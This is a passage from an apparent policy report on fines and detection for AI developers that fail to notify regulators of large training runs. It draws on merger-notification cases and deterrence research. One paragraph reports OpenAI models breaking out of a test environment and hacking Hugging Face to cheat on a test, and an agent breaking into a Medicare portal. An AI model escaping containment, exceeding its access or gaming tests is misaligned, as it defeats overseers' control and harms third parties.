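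These averages are a poor guide to how a frontier AI developer would respond. Almost half of the results in the 2014 review concern pollution, where an inspector can visit a factory and take a sample. Simpson and colleagues also note that corporate fines are often smaller than the harm done, so most companies in these studies probably did not face fines close to 3.75% of turnover. We can infer little about very large fines from the failure of small ones to deter.

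Fines also work differently from prison. Nagin's finding that extra severity adds little comes from adding years to prison sentences that are already long. Raising a rich company's fine from $200 million to $400 million about doubles its loss, and its finance department will notice. I therefore expect the size of a fine to matter more to AI companies than to burglars, although no study has tested this on AI companies. But the people who decide not to notify regulators may not pay any of the fine themselves.

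There are also so few frontier developers that their average response to a penalty is a poor guide to how any one of them will respond. A regulator may have a good source inside one company and none inside another, so the chance of being caught could be close to 1 for the first and close to 0 for the second.

A legal maximum limits how far better detection can make up for a small fine. Under the EU's 3% limit, the example developer could be fined at most $300 million, so the expected fine would cancel its $150 million gain only if p were at least 50%. Under California's $1 million maximum, the developer would still come out $149 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

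### When a fine becomes a fee

One well-known experiment combined near-certain detection with a very small fine. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six centres, chosen at random, began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four served as a control group. After week 16 the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

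Late pick-ups roughly doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended:

| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four comparison centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness increased in all six centres. Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine gave parents new information. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have refused to keep the child. They could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was probably the worst they could expect. That was a fair price, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. Another explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping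 a teacher waiting, and paying removed the guilt. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect that a very large one would have ended lateness altogether.

There are serious doubts about the study. The economist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted on Econlib, complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. In the blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), Nick Brown finds it hard to believe that no child joined, left or fell ill in 20 weeks. However, the published table gives only one enrolment figure per centre, so the researchers may have left out weekly attendance.

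In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini answered some of Rubinstein's criticisms with a second experiment. They recorded lateness family by family and got the managers to agree that Rubinstein could phone them. Lateness rose again in the six centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was greatest among families who had often been late before. This supports the first result, but the same two researchers ran both studies, and the second seems to exist only as a short draft.

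Commenters on the blog post also discuss an online survey that found the opposite. People asked to imagine being such a parent said a fine would make them less likely to be late. But people may misjudge how they would behave, and those who answer surveys for money may care more than most about small sums.

People can learn from a small fixed fine how little an offence will cost them. An AI company that ignores the government today cannot be sure what will follow, and the export controls on Anthropic's models show how far a government may go. If a statute set a flat fine of $1 million for any violation, as the House discussion draft would, a company might conclude that failing to notify would cost it only $1 million, which is less than 1% of the example developer's gain. Staff who wanted to notify would also find it harder to persuade their managers.

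"A Fine Is a Price" found that parents picked up their children from day care late more often once they were fined for it, and that they didn't go back to their old habits when the fine ended. Companies may respond differently because they have lawyers to work out the cost in advance and feel less guilt to begin with. Still, a low starting fine is risky if legislators plan to raise it later, because companies may also keep the habits they form under it. A law can make the fine look less like a fee by stating that a company that pays it must still notify the regulator.

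### How a regulator could find an unreported training run

How easily a regulator can catch a developer depends on when the law requires notice. If notice is due before release, the regulator can see the model on sale and check its own files for a notice, though it may still have to prove that the model was large enough for the law to apply. If notice is due before training, the regulator may see no sign of a breach for months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes several ways to look for undeclared training runs.

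Cloud companies are an obvious source of evidence, because many developers rent chips from them and their billing records already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network, in use for weeks, are good evidence of a large training run. These records give only an upper limit on the size of the run, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. The method also works less well when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation.

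A regulator could also ask chip sellers to report large sales and use the reports to map who owns the biggest clusters. A 2023 American order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. A cluster a tenth that size would have fallen below the American limit but could still pass the EU threshold in under 12 days, so a European reporting rule would need a much lower limit.

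Satellite images and electricity use can reveal an undeclared data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Erben and colleagues see such monitoring as a last resort for companies that regulators suspect of persistent fraud, because it is intrusive. Company accounts can help detect the largest projects. The example developer's $500 million training run is 5% of its yearly sales. But Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a run at the EU threshold costs only about $7 million, which would be too small to notice in the accounts of a company that size.

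Information requests take little effort, and the AI Office can already send them. A regulator can ask each known developer to list its large runs and to estimate the compute in two ways, from the hardware it used and from the size of the model. If the two estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, something is probably wrong. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer whose hardware figure was 1.8 × 10^25 could report 0.9 × 10^25 from the other method, just below the threshold, without arousing much suspicion. Requests also miss companies the regulator has never heard of, and a carefully prepared lie may succeed because the developer supplies the information itself.

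Once a model is public, the regulator can test it to estimate roughly how much compute went into it, because larger training runs generally produce better scores. Better training methods make this estimate less reliable, because an efficient small run could also score well. The bigger drawback is that customers can already use the model by the time the regulator tests it.

An employee can report what none of these sources would show, such as a false answer to an information request. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends such protection as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose. But an engineer may know the size of a training run without knowing whether the legal department sent a notice. A public list of notified models would let staff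 check. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office if the model's developer doesn't meet its documentation duties, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news article (高, 2026).

Developers could make a run harder to find by splitting it between sites or suppliers. For example, a run of 2 × 10^25 operations divided equally among four cloud companies would look to each of them like half the EU threshold. A company can also keep a model for its own use and never release it. The sources differ in how well they cope with these two cases:

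| Source | Training split between sites | Model used only in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Could find it only if someone adds up the suppliers' figures | Could find it, because the computing looks the same |
| Power, satellite and spending data | Show the sites but not that they are training one model | Show the capacity but not its purpose |
| Information requests | Work if the developer answers honestly | Work if the developer answers honestly |
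| Tests of public models | Work, because performance doesn't depend on location | Miss it completely |
| Whistleblowers | Work if someone knows the total | Work, and may be the best source |

Several weak sources can together give the regulator a fairly good chance of discovering a run. If three independent sources each have a 20% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the regulator then penalises four out of five of the developers it finds, p is about 39%, close to the figure for the example developer. But the sources may not be independent, because a company that hides a run well enough to mislead its cloud supplier will probably also limit what its staff know.

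### What governments learned late in 2026

Two incidents in 2026, neither involving a missed notice of a training run, suggest that governments can be slow to learn even about serious events. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, but it did not yet have those powers in July and so could not have demanded the information.

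The Australian government took longer to learn of a breach, finding out in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare data in June, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In both incidents, someone outside OpenAI owned the computers and had a chance to notice the intrusion. An unreported training run on a company's own machines has no outside victim who could notice it.

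Staffing limits how much a regulator can do with the information it gets. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. That is roughly one person for each company that received the office's first information requests. Hiring 100 more investigators at $200,000 a year each would cost a regulator $20 million a year. The expected harm from the example developer's missed notice is $50 million, so the new staff would pay for themselves if they prevented one such case every two and a half years.

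## What has happened to companies that skipped merger notification in the United States?

For almost fifty years, American companies have had to notify the government of large mergers. The cases against companies that failed to do so show how a daily penalty works in practice. Until 2026, the fines were tiny compared with the value of the deals.

### How the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act works

Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act in 1976 because the antitrust agencies rarely had a chance to block an illegal merger before it closed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. KKR & Co. Inc* (2025), the complaint in the largest case so far.

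Whether companies must notify regulators of a merger depends first on the size of the deal. Hughes Hubbard's *FTC announces new HSR thresholds* lists the limits for 2026. Deals below $133.9 million need no notice. Between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the parties generally have to file only if one has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, they must file however small the companies are, unless an exemption applies.

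Both sides then send a form to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. They attach "Item 4" documents, the studies written by or for their officers and directors on matters such as market shares and competitors. An officer of each company certifies under penalty of perjury that the form is complete. The waiting period, usually 30 days, begins only when both forms are complete. The agencies can extend it by asking for more information, and they can ask a court to stop a deal they object to.

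A company that breaks any of these rules owes a penalty for each day of the violation, whether or not the merger harms competition. The maximum was $10,000 a day in 1976 and is now $53,088, or about $19.4 million a year. It normally rises with inflation every January, but OMB, the White House budget office, canceled this year's increase because a lapse in government funding had left no consumer price figure for October 2025 (*Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). The maximum was still $53,088 in September, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces 'Historic' $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026).

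A judge can choose any amount up to the maximum. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) lists five factors that courts weigh: good or bad faith, injury to the public, ability to pay, the need to remove the benefit of the violation, and the need to uphold the government's authority. The Act also allows penalties against individual officers, directors and partners. If a company falls substantially short of the notification rules, a court can order it to comply, extend the waiting period and grant other relief.

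The daily penalty rate is the same for every deal, unlike European merger fines, which can rise with a company's sales. The maximum penalty for a full year is 14% of the price of the smallest deal that needs a notice, but 0.3% of the price of a $6.9 billion deal. If two companies closed a deal without waiting and filed their forms the same day, each would risk 30 days of penalties, or about $1.6 million.

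Companies break the Act in three main ways. Some complete the deal without filing, and the penalty runs until they have filed late and served the waiting period. In gun-jumping, the buyer starts to run the other business before the waiting period ends, even if the companies filed correctly. Companies can also file an incomplete form, so the waiting period never legally begins.

### Leniency for a first mistake

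A company that discovers it missed a notice can make a corrective filing, which consists of the ordinary form and a letter, signed by a company official, explaining what went wrong. The FTC may then seek a penalty for every day of the violation, or it may write back that the company broke the law but that the FTC won't recommend a penalty. The FTC's letter doesn't stop the agencies from acting later.

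The agencies usually forgive a first failure if it was an honest mistake. The investment conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway once acquired a few more shares in a company and did not count them together with the shares it already held. The FTC did not seek a penalty because Berkshire promised to set up a compliance programme.

Repeat offenders have been fined. An investor named Okumus paid $180,000 for a missed filing that he said was inadvertent, according to LexBlog. He had already missed one in 2014 for shares in the same company. The National Law Review describes a company director who paid $480,000 after an earlier violation had brought no fine. Ignorance of the law may not excuse a missed filing either. In a case against the investor Ryan Cohen, the FTC reasoned that someone who buys shares on the open market does so deliberately and should know the rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Recent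 HSR enforcement action underscores that the FTC is not playing games*.

This leniency keeps a penalty that grows daily from discouraging late notices. A company that found its mistake after two years would face a maximum penalty of about $38.8 million, but it can expect to pay nothing for a first honest mistake. However, a company may describe a deliberate violation as an honest mistake, and the agencies have only its letter as evidence unless they investigate.

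### XCL, Verdun and EP Energy

In July 2021 the oil producer Verdun agreed to buy a competitor, EP Energy, for $1.4 billion. Verdun shared its management with a third producer, XCL. The companies filed their notices, but the FTC alleged that XCL and Verdun began to control EP's business on the day they signed the contract.

A law firm's account on the CLS Blue Sky Blog describes how the contract did this. EP had to stop work on certain new wells unless the buyers approved it, and needed their permission to spend more than $250,000, even on routine business. The parties expected that EP might fail to supply some customers as a result, so the buyers agreed to bear the financial risk. XCL staff supervised EP's plans for new wells and dealt with its customers in Utah, while Verdun and EP coordinated prices for customers in Texas. According to the FTC, EP ran short of oil when American prices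 were at their highest in years.

After 94 days, the companies changed the contract on 27 October 2021 to let EP run itself again. They settled in January 2025 for $5.6 million, then a record for gun-jumping. XCL and Verdun together owed half, and EP owed the other half.

The maximum fine was then $51,744 a day, or about $4.9 million per violator for 94 days. The companies paid 58% of the combined maximum if the two buyers count as one violator and EP as another, or 38% if all three count separately. The fine was 0.4% of the price of the deal.

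The main remedy other than money came earlier, in March 2022, when the companies agreed to sell all of EP's business in Utah. The FTC had found that the merger would combine two of only four significant producers in the state's Uinta Basin. The companies would presumably have faced the same demand if they had waited as required, so the sale was not a punishment for gun-jumping.

### Edwards and Genesis

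Edwards Lifesciences, a medical device maker, wanted to buy JC Medical from Genesis MedTech. JC Medical was testing a heart valve that doctors can implant through a blood vessel. Edwards was also negotiating to buy JenaValve, the only other company with such a valve in American trials for the same heart condition. Genesis did not know about those talks, according to Bracewell (2026), and Edwards feared that a government review of the JC Medical purchase would delay both deals.

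Deals worth up to $119.5 million needed no notice at the time, but Genesis thought JC Medical was worth $125 million to $150 million. The FTC (2026) alleged that the companies avoided giving notice by splitting the payment. Edwards paid $115 million for JC Medical, plus possible later payments, and invested another $25 million in Genesis.

Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR* cites as evidence a single email in which JC Medical sent the terms for both payments, which made clear that they belonged to one transaction. It also quotes Edwards's later explanation that it had not needed to file because the purchase was "below the threshold!" and that this was "Intentional".

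When companies structure a deal to avoid filing, the Act applies to the deal's substance, so the FTC counted part of the $25 million as payment for JC Medical. AI laws need a similar rule for developers that split a training run to stay under a compute threshold.

Edwards completed the purchase on 22 July 2024 and announced the JenaValve deal two days later. The FTC's investigation of the JenaValve deal gave the agency a reason to look closely at the earlier purchase. A court blocked the JenaValve deal in January 2026, and Edwards abandoned it.

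In July 2026 Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, the largest penalty yet for a failure to file. Both denied breaking the law. The violation lasted 721 days, so each company faced a maximum penalty of about $38.3 million. Edwards's penalty was 26% of that maximum and Genesis's was 5%. Together the penalties equaled 8.6% of the $140 million that Edwards had spent.

Edwards must also give the FTC at least 30 days' written notice before it buys any stake, at any price, in a company that sells or is testing this kind of valve in the United States. It must run an antitrust compliance programme with a named officer in charge.

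### KKR

KKR is one of the world's largest private equity firms, which buy companies to run and later sell. It had to make more than 100 HSR filings between 2021 and January 2025, when the Justice Department sued it over 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. The department alleged that KKR made no filing before closing two deals, altered documents in at least eight filings and left required documents out of at least ten, some of which also had altered documents.

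KKR completed two deals in April 2021 without filing first. It bought shares in AppLovin for about $6.9 billion and the company Adjust for between $376 million and $919 million. It did not file for either until that December. In a letter, it told the FTC that the failures were "inadvertent" and "exceptional", the kind of explanation that usually earns leniency. The Justice Department later alleged that KKR had also submitted deficient filings for other deals before and after that letter.

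The altered documents are the strongest evidence that some of this was deliberate. When KKR bought Emsi, a company that analyses job markets, a partner marked the "Competitive Behavior" row of a chart as needing revision "for HSR purposes", and a colleague deleted the row. KKR also left out 28 documents, some of which described a market with only two players, Emsi and a company KKR already owned. After the merger, a consultant recommended raising prices by about 20%, partly because there was less competition. For another deal, KKR's staff removed 40 of one document's 48 pages before filing it.

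In March 2022, KKR sent only two Item 4 documents for its planned purchase of TalentNeuron, Emsi's main competitor. The small number helped draw the government's attention. The Antitrust Division remarked on it and later subpoenaed more documents. The Justice Department ran civil and criminal investigations for nearly three years before it sued, according to Mondaq's *DOJ files unprecedented suit challenging allegedly deficient HSR filings*.

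KKR denied the allegations and sued the government, calling any omissions "minor, unintentional and irrelevant", according to a law firm's memo on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In its suit, KKR argued that the rules don't cover most drafts, or valuation material with no bearing on competition. It also accused the Justice Department of misleadingly cutting an email in which staff agreed that "less is more" in a filing. The department replied that KKR itself had blacked out the missing words before handing over the email. According to the memo, neither agency claimed that any of the acquisitions broke antitrust law.

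KKR and the Justice Department settled for $250 million on 26 August 2026, before a judge had ruled on either suit. KKR admitted no wrongdoing. According to Bracewell, the Justice Department said it accepted less than the maximum penalty because KKR was willing to settle and had already set up a stronger compliance programme. Claims Journal reports that the two sides had reached a tentative deal for about the same sum before the 2024 election, so the lawsuit brought in little or no extra money.

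The Justice Department had put the maximum penalty at more than $650 million, so KKR paid at most 38% of it. The 16 deals were worth more than $24.7 billion, and the fine was about 1% of that. These figures may make the settlement look harsher than it was, because 11 of the filings were still uncorrected when the government sued. If they had stayed that way until the settlement, the maximum would have grown by about $584,000 a day, to nearly $1 billion, and KKR would have paid about a quarter of it.

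The government had also asked the court to make KKR give up its unlawful gains and to order "structural" relief, which can mean selling businesses. Law firms' summaries of the settlement mention neither remedy. The settlement ended the criminal investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulation and Order* (2026) also releases KKR, its staff and the companies it owns from HSR claims over any filing due before the lawsuit.

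Peoples Gazette's *KKR agrees to pay record $250 million penalty for federal pre-merger violations* (2026) reports that KKR then said the penalty would have "no financial impact" on the firm or its investors because outside law firms would reimburse all of it. If so, the largest HSR fine in history left KKR with only its legal bills, lost management time and damage to its reputation. The fine F in the deterrence formula would then be $250 million for the law firms and zero for KKR.

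The fine may still have some effect if the lawyers pay it, because lawyers who expect to pay for a client's bad filing will check the next one more carefully. But the government alleged that KKR's staff had kept some documents from its lawyers, and fining the lawyers gives them no way to deter that staff. An AI law could bar a developer from passing its fine on to an adviser or insurer.

### How much the penalties cost

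| Case | Payment | Share of the daily maximum | Share of deal value | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCL, Verdun and EP Energy (gun-jumping) | $5.6 million | 58%, counting the buyers as one violator | 0.4% | Sale of EP's Utah business under an earlier agreement |
| Edwards and Genesis (failure to file) | $12 million | 26% for Edwards, 5% for Genesis | 8.6% | Advance notice of future purchases; compliance programme |
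| KKR (incomplete filings and two failures to file) | $250 million | At most 38% | 1% | End of criminal investigation; compliance programme already in place |

KKR's fine was more than 20 times any earlier HSR penalty, so nobody had paid more than $12.5 million in the Act's first fifty years, and most penalties were far smaller. Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February* describes a $1.1 million penalty in UnitedHealth's purchase of Amedisys as significant.

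KKR paid so much because the government counted 16 deals and more than 10,000 days of violations. It paid a smaller share of its maximum penalty than the oil companies did, although the allegations against it were more serious. The oil companies together paid about $60,000 a day, while Edwards and Genesis paid about $17,000 a day for a violation more than seven times as long. Three settlements are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a daily penalty deters less when the agencies negotiate the total afterwards, because a developer that expects a discount for a long violation has less reason to end it quickly.

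Nobody has published an estimate of what these companies gained, so the fines can't be tested properly against the formula F > G / p. In the AppLovin purchase, KKR filed 228 days late and then had to wait the required 30 days. The maximum fine for those 258 days would be about $13.7 million at the current rate, or 0.2% of the price. If closing early had been worth more than that, a company would have come out ahead even if it was certain to be caught and to pay the maximum.

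### Did companies comply anyway?

Most companies seem to have filed even though the fines were small. The FTC's *Procedures For Submitting Post-Consummation Filings* (2004) noted that companies called "several times a year" to report a deal they had closed without notice. Even KKR, the government's worst case, allegedly missed only two filings outright in a period when it had to make more than 100. Several of the other known failures involved individual investors who bought shares, rather than companies that hid a merger.

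This evidence leaves out violations that the agencies never found, which nobody can count. It is also better evidence of whether companies file than of what they put in the form. KKR said its filing process was consistent with industry practice. If that is true, many other companies may have sent incomplete filings too.

Companies probably file mainly for reasons other than fear of a fine. A merger is hard to hide, since customers, staff and competitors notice when a business gets a new owner, and companies often announce their deals. Buyer and seller both have to file, and each faces its own penalty, so one company can rarely break the rule alone. The officer who signs the form risks a perjury charge.

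Filing also adds little burden for most deals, because they raise no competition concerns and can close after 30 days. Skipping the notice doesn't protect an anticompetitive merger from a later challenge. The Antitrust Division opened an investigation of the Emsi deal two years after it closed.

Firms that make many deals have a further reason to be careful. The FTC has warned that it may discover that a company left a document out of one filing when the company submits that document with a later one, according to JD Supra's *FTC issues three important reminders*. No study in this record separates these causes, but together they could explain why a maximum penalty of $53,088 a day has been enough for most companies.

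### Where the comparison with AI fails

Few of these pressures apply to a training run, which a developer can complete without a seller, a lender or a public announcement. If only the developer has to notify, no second company would also be breaking the law. A fine that worked for mergers, where most violations would be discovered anyway, could therefore be much too small for an unreported training run.

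Merger notification is a closer comparison if AI developers must give notice before release, because a public launch is as visible as a completed merger. Even then, a developer may gain much more than a merging company by not waiting. A 30-day delay matters little to most merging companies, but in the example it costs the AI developer $150 million.

KKR's case also raises the problem of notices that omit important information, which AI regulators may encounter more often than missing notices. A developer might report a model on time but leave out a test that went badly. The Antitrust Division grew suspicious partly because it had seen thousands of filings and knew how many documents to expect. The European AI Office doesn't have that experience yet. It could gain some by asking every developer for the same list of tests and results, which would make omissions easier to notice. Developers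 that release several models a year would then face the same risk as firms that make many deals, because each new notice could expose an omission in the last one.

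## What do European merger fines show about penalties based on turnover?

The European Union's maximum fine for failing to notify a merger is 10% of the company's worldwide turnover, so it rises with sales, unlike the American daily penalty. For the example developer, the maximum would be $1 billion. In 2023 the European Commission imposed its largest fine of this kind, the full 10%, on the American gene-sequencing company Illumina, which never had to pay it.

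### The duty to notify and the duty to wait

The EU Merger Regulation of 2004 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Commission before carrying it out (Article 4(1)) and to wait for the Commission's approval before going ahead (Article 7(1)). The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its total turnover for breaking either rule, deliberately or through negligence. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, which the AI Act also lists as factors.

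A company can ask the Commission for permission to go ahead with a merger before it is cleared. The Commission weighs the harm delay would do to the company or others against the threat to competition, and it can attach conditions. A waiting period for AI models could copy this rule.

### Altice and PT Portugal

Altice, a telecoms group based in the Netherlands, agreed on 9 December 2014 to buy the operator PT Portugal from the Brazilian company Oi. *Altice Group Lux Sàrl c Commission européenne* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's final judgment in the case, records that Altice had told the European Commission about its plan in October, before signing. Altice asked for a case team three days after signing and formally notified the Commission of the deal on 25 February 2015. The Commission approved the purchase on 20 April, on condition that Altice sold two other Portuguese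 subsidiaries.

From the day of signing, the contract required Oi to get Altice's written consent for many of PT Portugal's contracts and management decisions, and to compensate Altice if it acted without consent. The EU's General Court, which heard the first appeal, found that this went beyond what Altice needed to protect the value of the business. The Commission also found seven occasions on which Altice had influenced PT Portugal's business before approval, some of them before the notification. The Commission had learned from press reports that executives of the two companies had met.

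In April 2018 the Commission imposed two fines of €62.25 million, one for each duty. Altice appealed twice, and only the fine for not notifying changed:

| Decision | Fine for not notifying | Fine for not waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2018 | €62.25 million | €62.25 million | €124.5 million |
| General Court, 2021 | €56.03 million | €62.25 million | €118.28 million |
| Court of Justice, 2023 | €52.91 million | €62.25 million | €115.16 million |

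Altice complained that the Commission had punished it twice for the same conduct. The Court of Justice disagreed, because one article requires a company to notify a merger and the other forbids it to carry out the merger before approval. According to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2023), the Commission needs separate fines to distinguish a company that notified but did not wait for approval from one that did neither.

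The two breaches also differ in duration. A company breaches Article 4(1) the moment it starts to carry out a merger without notifying, and that breach is then complete. The breach of Article 7(1) continues for as long as the company acts without approval, which by Altice's count was 137 days. Altice argued that if €62.25 million was a fair fine for 137 days, the fine for a one-day breach should be no more than €450,000. The Commission replied that the fine for failing to notify could not be calculated by the day because that breach had no duration, and that €450,000 would not deter anyone.

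The Court of Justice held that two equal fines can be lawful, but that the Commission must explain why a momentary breach and a lasting one deserve the same amount, and had not done so. The Court cancelled the fine for not notifying and set a new one. It treated the breach as serious by nature and at least negligent, and gave Altice credit for approaching the Commission early.

The final fine was 15% below the original. The General Court had already taken off 10% for Altice's early contact with the Commission. If that discount stayed the same, the difference between a momentary breach and one of 137 days accounted for only another 5% of the original fine, though the Court gave no breakdown. Under a daily penalty, a 137-day breach would have cost 137 times as much as a one-day breach.

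The two fines together came to less than 0.5% of Altice's 2017 turnover. Each breach could be fined up to 10% of turnover, so Altice paid less than a fortieth of the combined maximum.

### Should the two fines be equal?

Separate fines for failing to notify and failing to wait help deter companies from committing both violations. If the law penalised only the failure to wait, a company that had already decided to go ahead early would face no extra fine for also failing to notify. The same reasoning gives a rough size for each fine.

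Suppose a law on AI models had separate fines for failing to notify the regulator and for releasing a model without waiting 30 days. If the example developer gave notice on time but released the model at once, the regulator would know about the model and could see it on sale, so the chance of a penalty would be close to 1. A $150 million fine for not waiting would cancel the developer's $150 million gain. If the developer gave no notice, the chance of a penalty would fall to 40%, and the two fines would have to total $375 million to cancel the gain. The fine for not notifying would therefore have to be $225 million, one and a half times the fine for not waiting.

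In general, the fine for not notifying should be (1 − p) / p times the fine for not waiting, where p is the probability that a company that doesn't notify is caught. The two fines should be equal only if p is 50%. If p is 20%, the fine for not notifying should be four times as large.

The courts in Altice did the opposite and made the fine for not notifying the smaller of the two. That suited the facts, because Altice had told the Commission about the deal months before and its late notice hid very little. A developer that says nothing about a training run would hide more. The Court left the amounts to the circumstances of each case, so the Commission could set a larger fine for silence if it justified the amount under the three factors in the law. Difficulty of detection is not one of those factors, although the Court did say that a fine must deter.

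### Illumina and GRAIL

Illumina completed its purchase of GRAIL, a company developing a blood test for cancer, while the Commission was still investigating the deal. The Commission later prohibited it. In July 2023 the Commission fined Illumina €432 million for not waiting, an offence known as gun-jumping. It fined GRAIL a symbolic €1,000 because it had never before penalised the target of a takeover for gun-jumping, as Willkie (2023) explains.

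According to Medical Device Network's *European Commission deals record €432m fine to Illumina over Grail*, the Commission found that Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the high break-up fee it would owe if it did not take over GRAIL. Illumina had also considered the profits it might make by closing the deal early, even if the Commission later forced it to sell GRAIL.

A fine F deters a violation if F > G / p, where G is the company's gain and p is the probability of being caught. Illumina's gain included the possible profits from the deal and the break-up fee it avoided paying. The Commission was already reviewing the deal, so p looked close to 1. Illumina went ahead anyway, although the Commission could fine it 10% of its turnover.

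The evidence for this calculation comes from the Commission, and no court tested it. Illumina also argued that the Commission had no right to review the deal, so it had reason to hope it would never pay the fine. If it gave that argument a 50% chance of success, its expected fine was €216 million instead of €432 million. The case is therefore weak evidence that a fine of 10% of turnover is too small. It better supports the claim that a company's lawyers and finance staff will treat even the largest fine as one cost among several.

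An AI developer could face something like a break-up fee if it has promised a large customer a model by a certain date, or would lose an investment by missing a launch. Its gain from skipping a waiting period would then include avoiding that loss as well as the lost sales. If the example developer would also owe a customer $100 million for late delivery, its gain would rise from $150 million to $250 million and the minimum fine from $375 million to $625 million, while its turnover would stay the same.

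After acquiring GRAIL, Illumina kept it separate from the rest of its business, and the Commission counted this in Illumina's favour. riskcompliance.biz's *Illumina and GRAIL fined for implementing their acquisition* reports that the Commission then imposed €432 million because the legal ceiling did not allow more. Illumina would apparently have paid the same if it had merged the two businesses completely. A regulator can avoid this by applying the ceiling first and subtracting the discount afterwards, so that a company facing the maximum fine still pays less if it limits the damage.

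### How Illumina's fine disappeared

GRAIL was too small for the deal to require notification under the ordinary EU rules. In *Illumina & GRAIL v/ Commission* (2024), Commission official Ulla Schwager traces the Commission's involvement to a 2016 evaluation, which found that the Commission was missing purchases of innovative start-ups with little or no turnover. In 2020 the Commission announced that it would accept referrals from national authorities under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, even for deals those authorities could not review themselves. It published guidance on this in March 2021.

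The General Court approved this approach in 2022, but the Court of Justice reversed that ruling on 3 September 2024. According to Eubelius' *Illumina/GRAIL*, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not encourage or accept a referral from a national authority that has no power over the deal under its own law. The Commission therefore had no jurisdiction over Illumina and GRAIL, and the fine lost its legal basis.

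Three days later the Commission withdrew the fine, the prohibition and the order to undo the deal, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2024). Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2026) write in *Merger Control 2026* that the Court annulled the fine. Under both accounts the fine no longer stands, because it depended on the decisions to take up the case, which the Court annulled.

The Commission could not fine Illumina for breaking a duty that did not apply, whatever the company had planned. The judgment did not consider whether the €432 million fine was too high or whether Illumina had acted deliberately.

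National legislatures have partly closed the gap that the Commission tried to close with guidance. MLex's *Illumina’s EU court win sees judges stand up for dealmakers’ rights* lists eight countries, including Italy, Denmark and Sweden, whose authorities can call in deals that are too small to require notice. In theory those authorities can still refer such deals to the Commission.

### Turnover and the gain from a breach

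A turnover-based ceiling is easy to apply, because the company has already published the figure, and it prevents a flat maximum from becoming trivial for the largest firms. But turnover says little about what a company gained from a particular breach. Suppose three developers of different sizes each gain $150 million by releasing a model 30 days early, and each faces a 40% chance of a penalty. Each needs a fine of at least $375 million to cancel the gain:

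| Yearly turnover | Ceiling at 3% | Ceiling at 10% | Can the fine reach $375 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $30 million | $100 million | No |
| $10 billion | $300 million | $1 billion | Only at 10% |
| $100 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

The high ceiling for the largest company does little harm, because a regulator can fine it less than the maximum, but the low ceiling for the smallest one is a problem. An AI laboratory with $1 billion in sales last year could gain $150 million in 30 days if it has a very valuable model this year.

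The choice of year also affects the maximum fine. Article 101 of the AI Act bases its ceiling on turnover in the preceding financial year. If a laboratory's sales rose from $2 billion to $10 billion in a year, a 3% ceiling would be $60 million on the earlier figure and $300 million on the later one. In Altice's case, the Court compared the fines with turnover in 2017, the year before the Commission's decision, although the breach took place in 2014 and 2015. If the courts read Article 101 in the same way, a slow investigation would raise the ceiling for a growing developer and lower it for one whose sales are falling.

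If the maximum fine is purely a percentage of turnover, a company with no sales can't be fined. The AI Act avoids this with an alternative maximum of €15 million, which the Merger Regulation lacks. But €15 million is only about 3% of what the example developer spent on training. A law could instead set the maximum at the highest of a share of turnover, a share of the training cost, or a multiple of the gain.

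### Cases in 2025 and 2026

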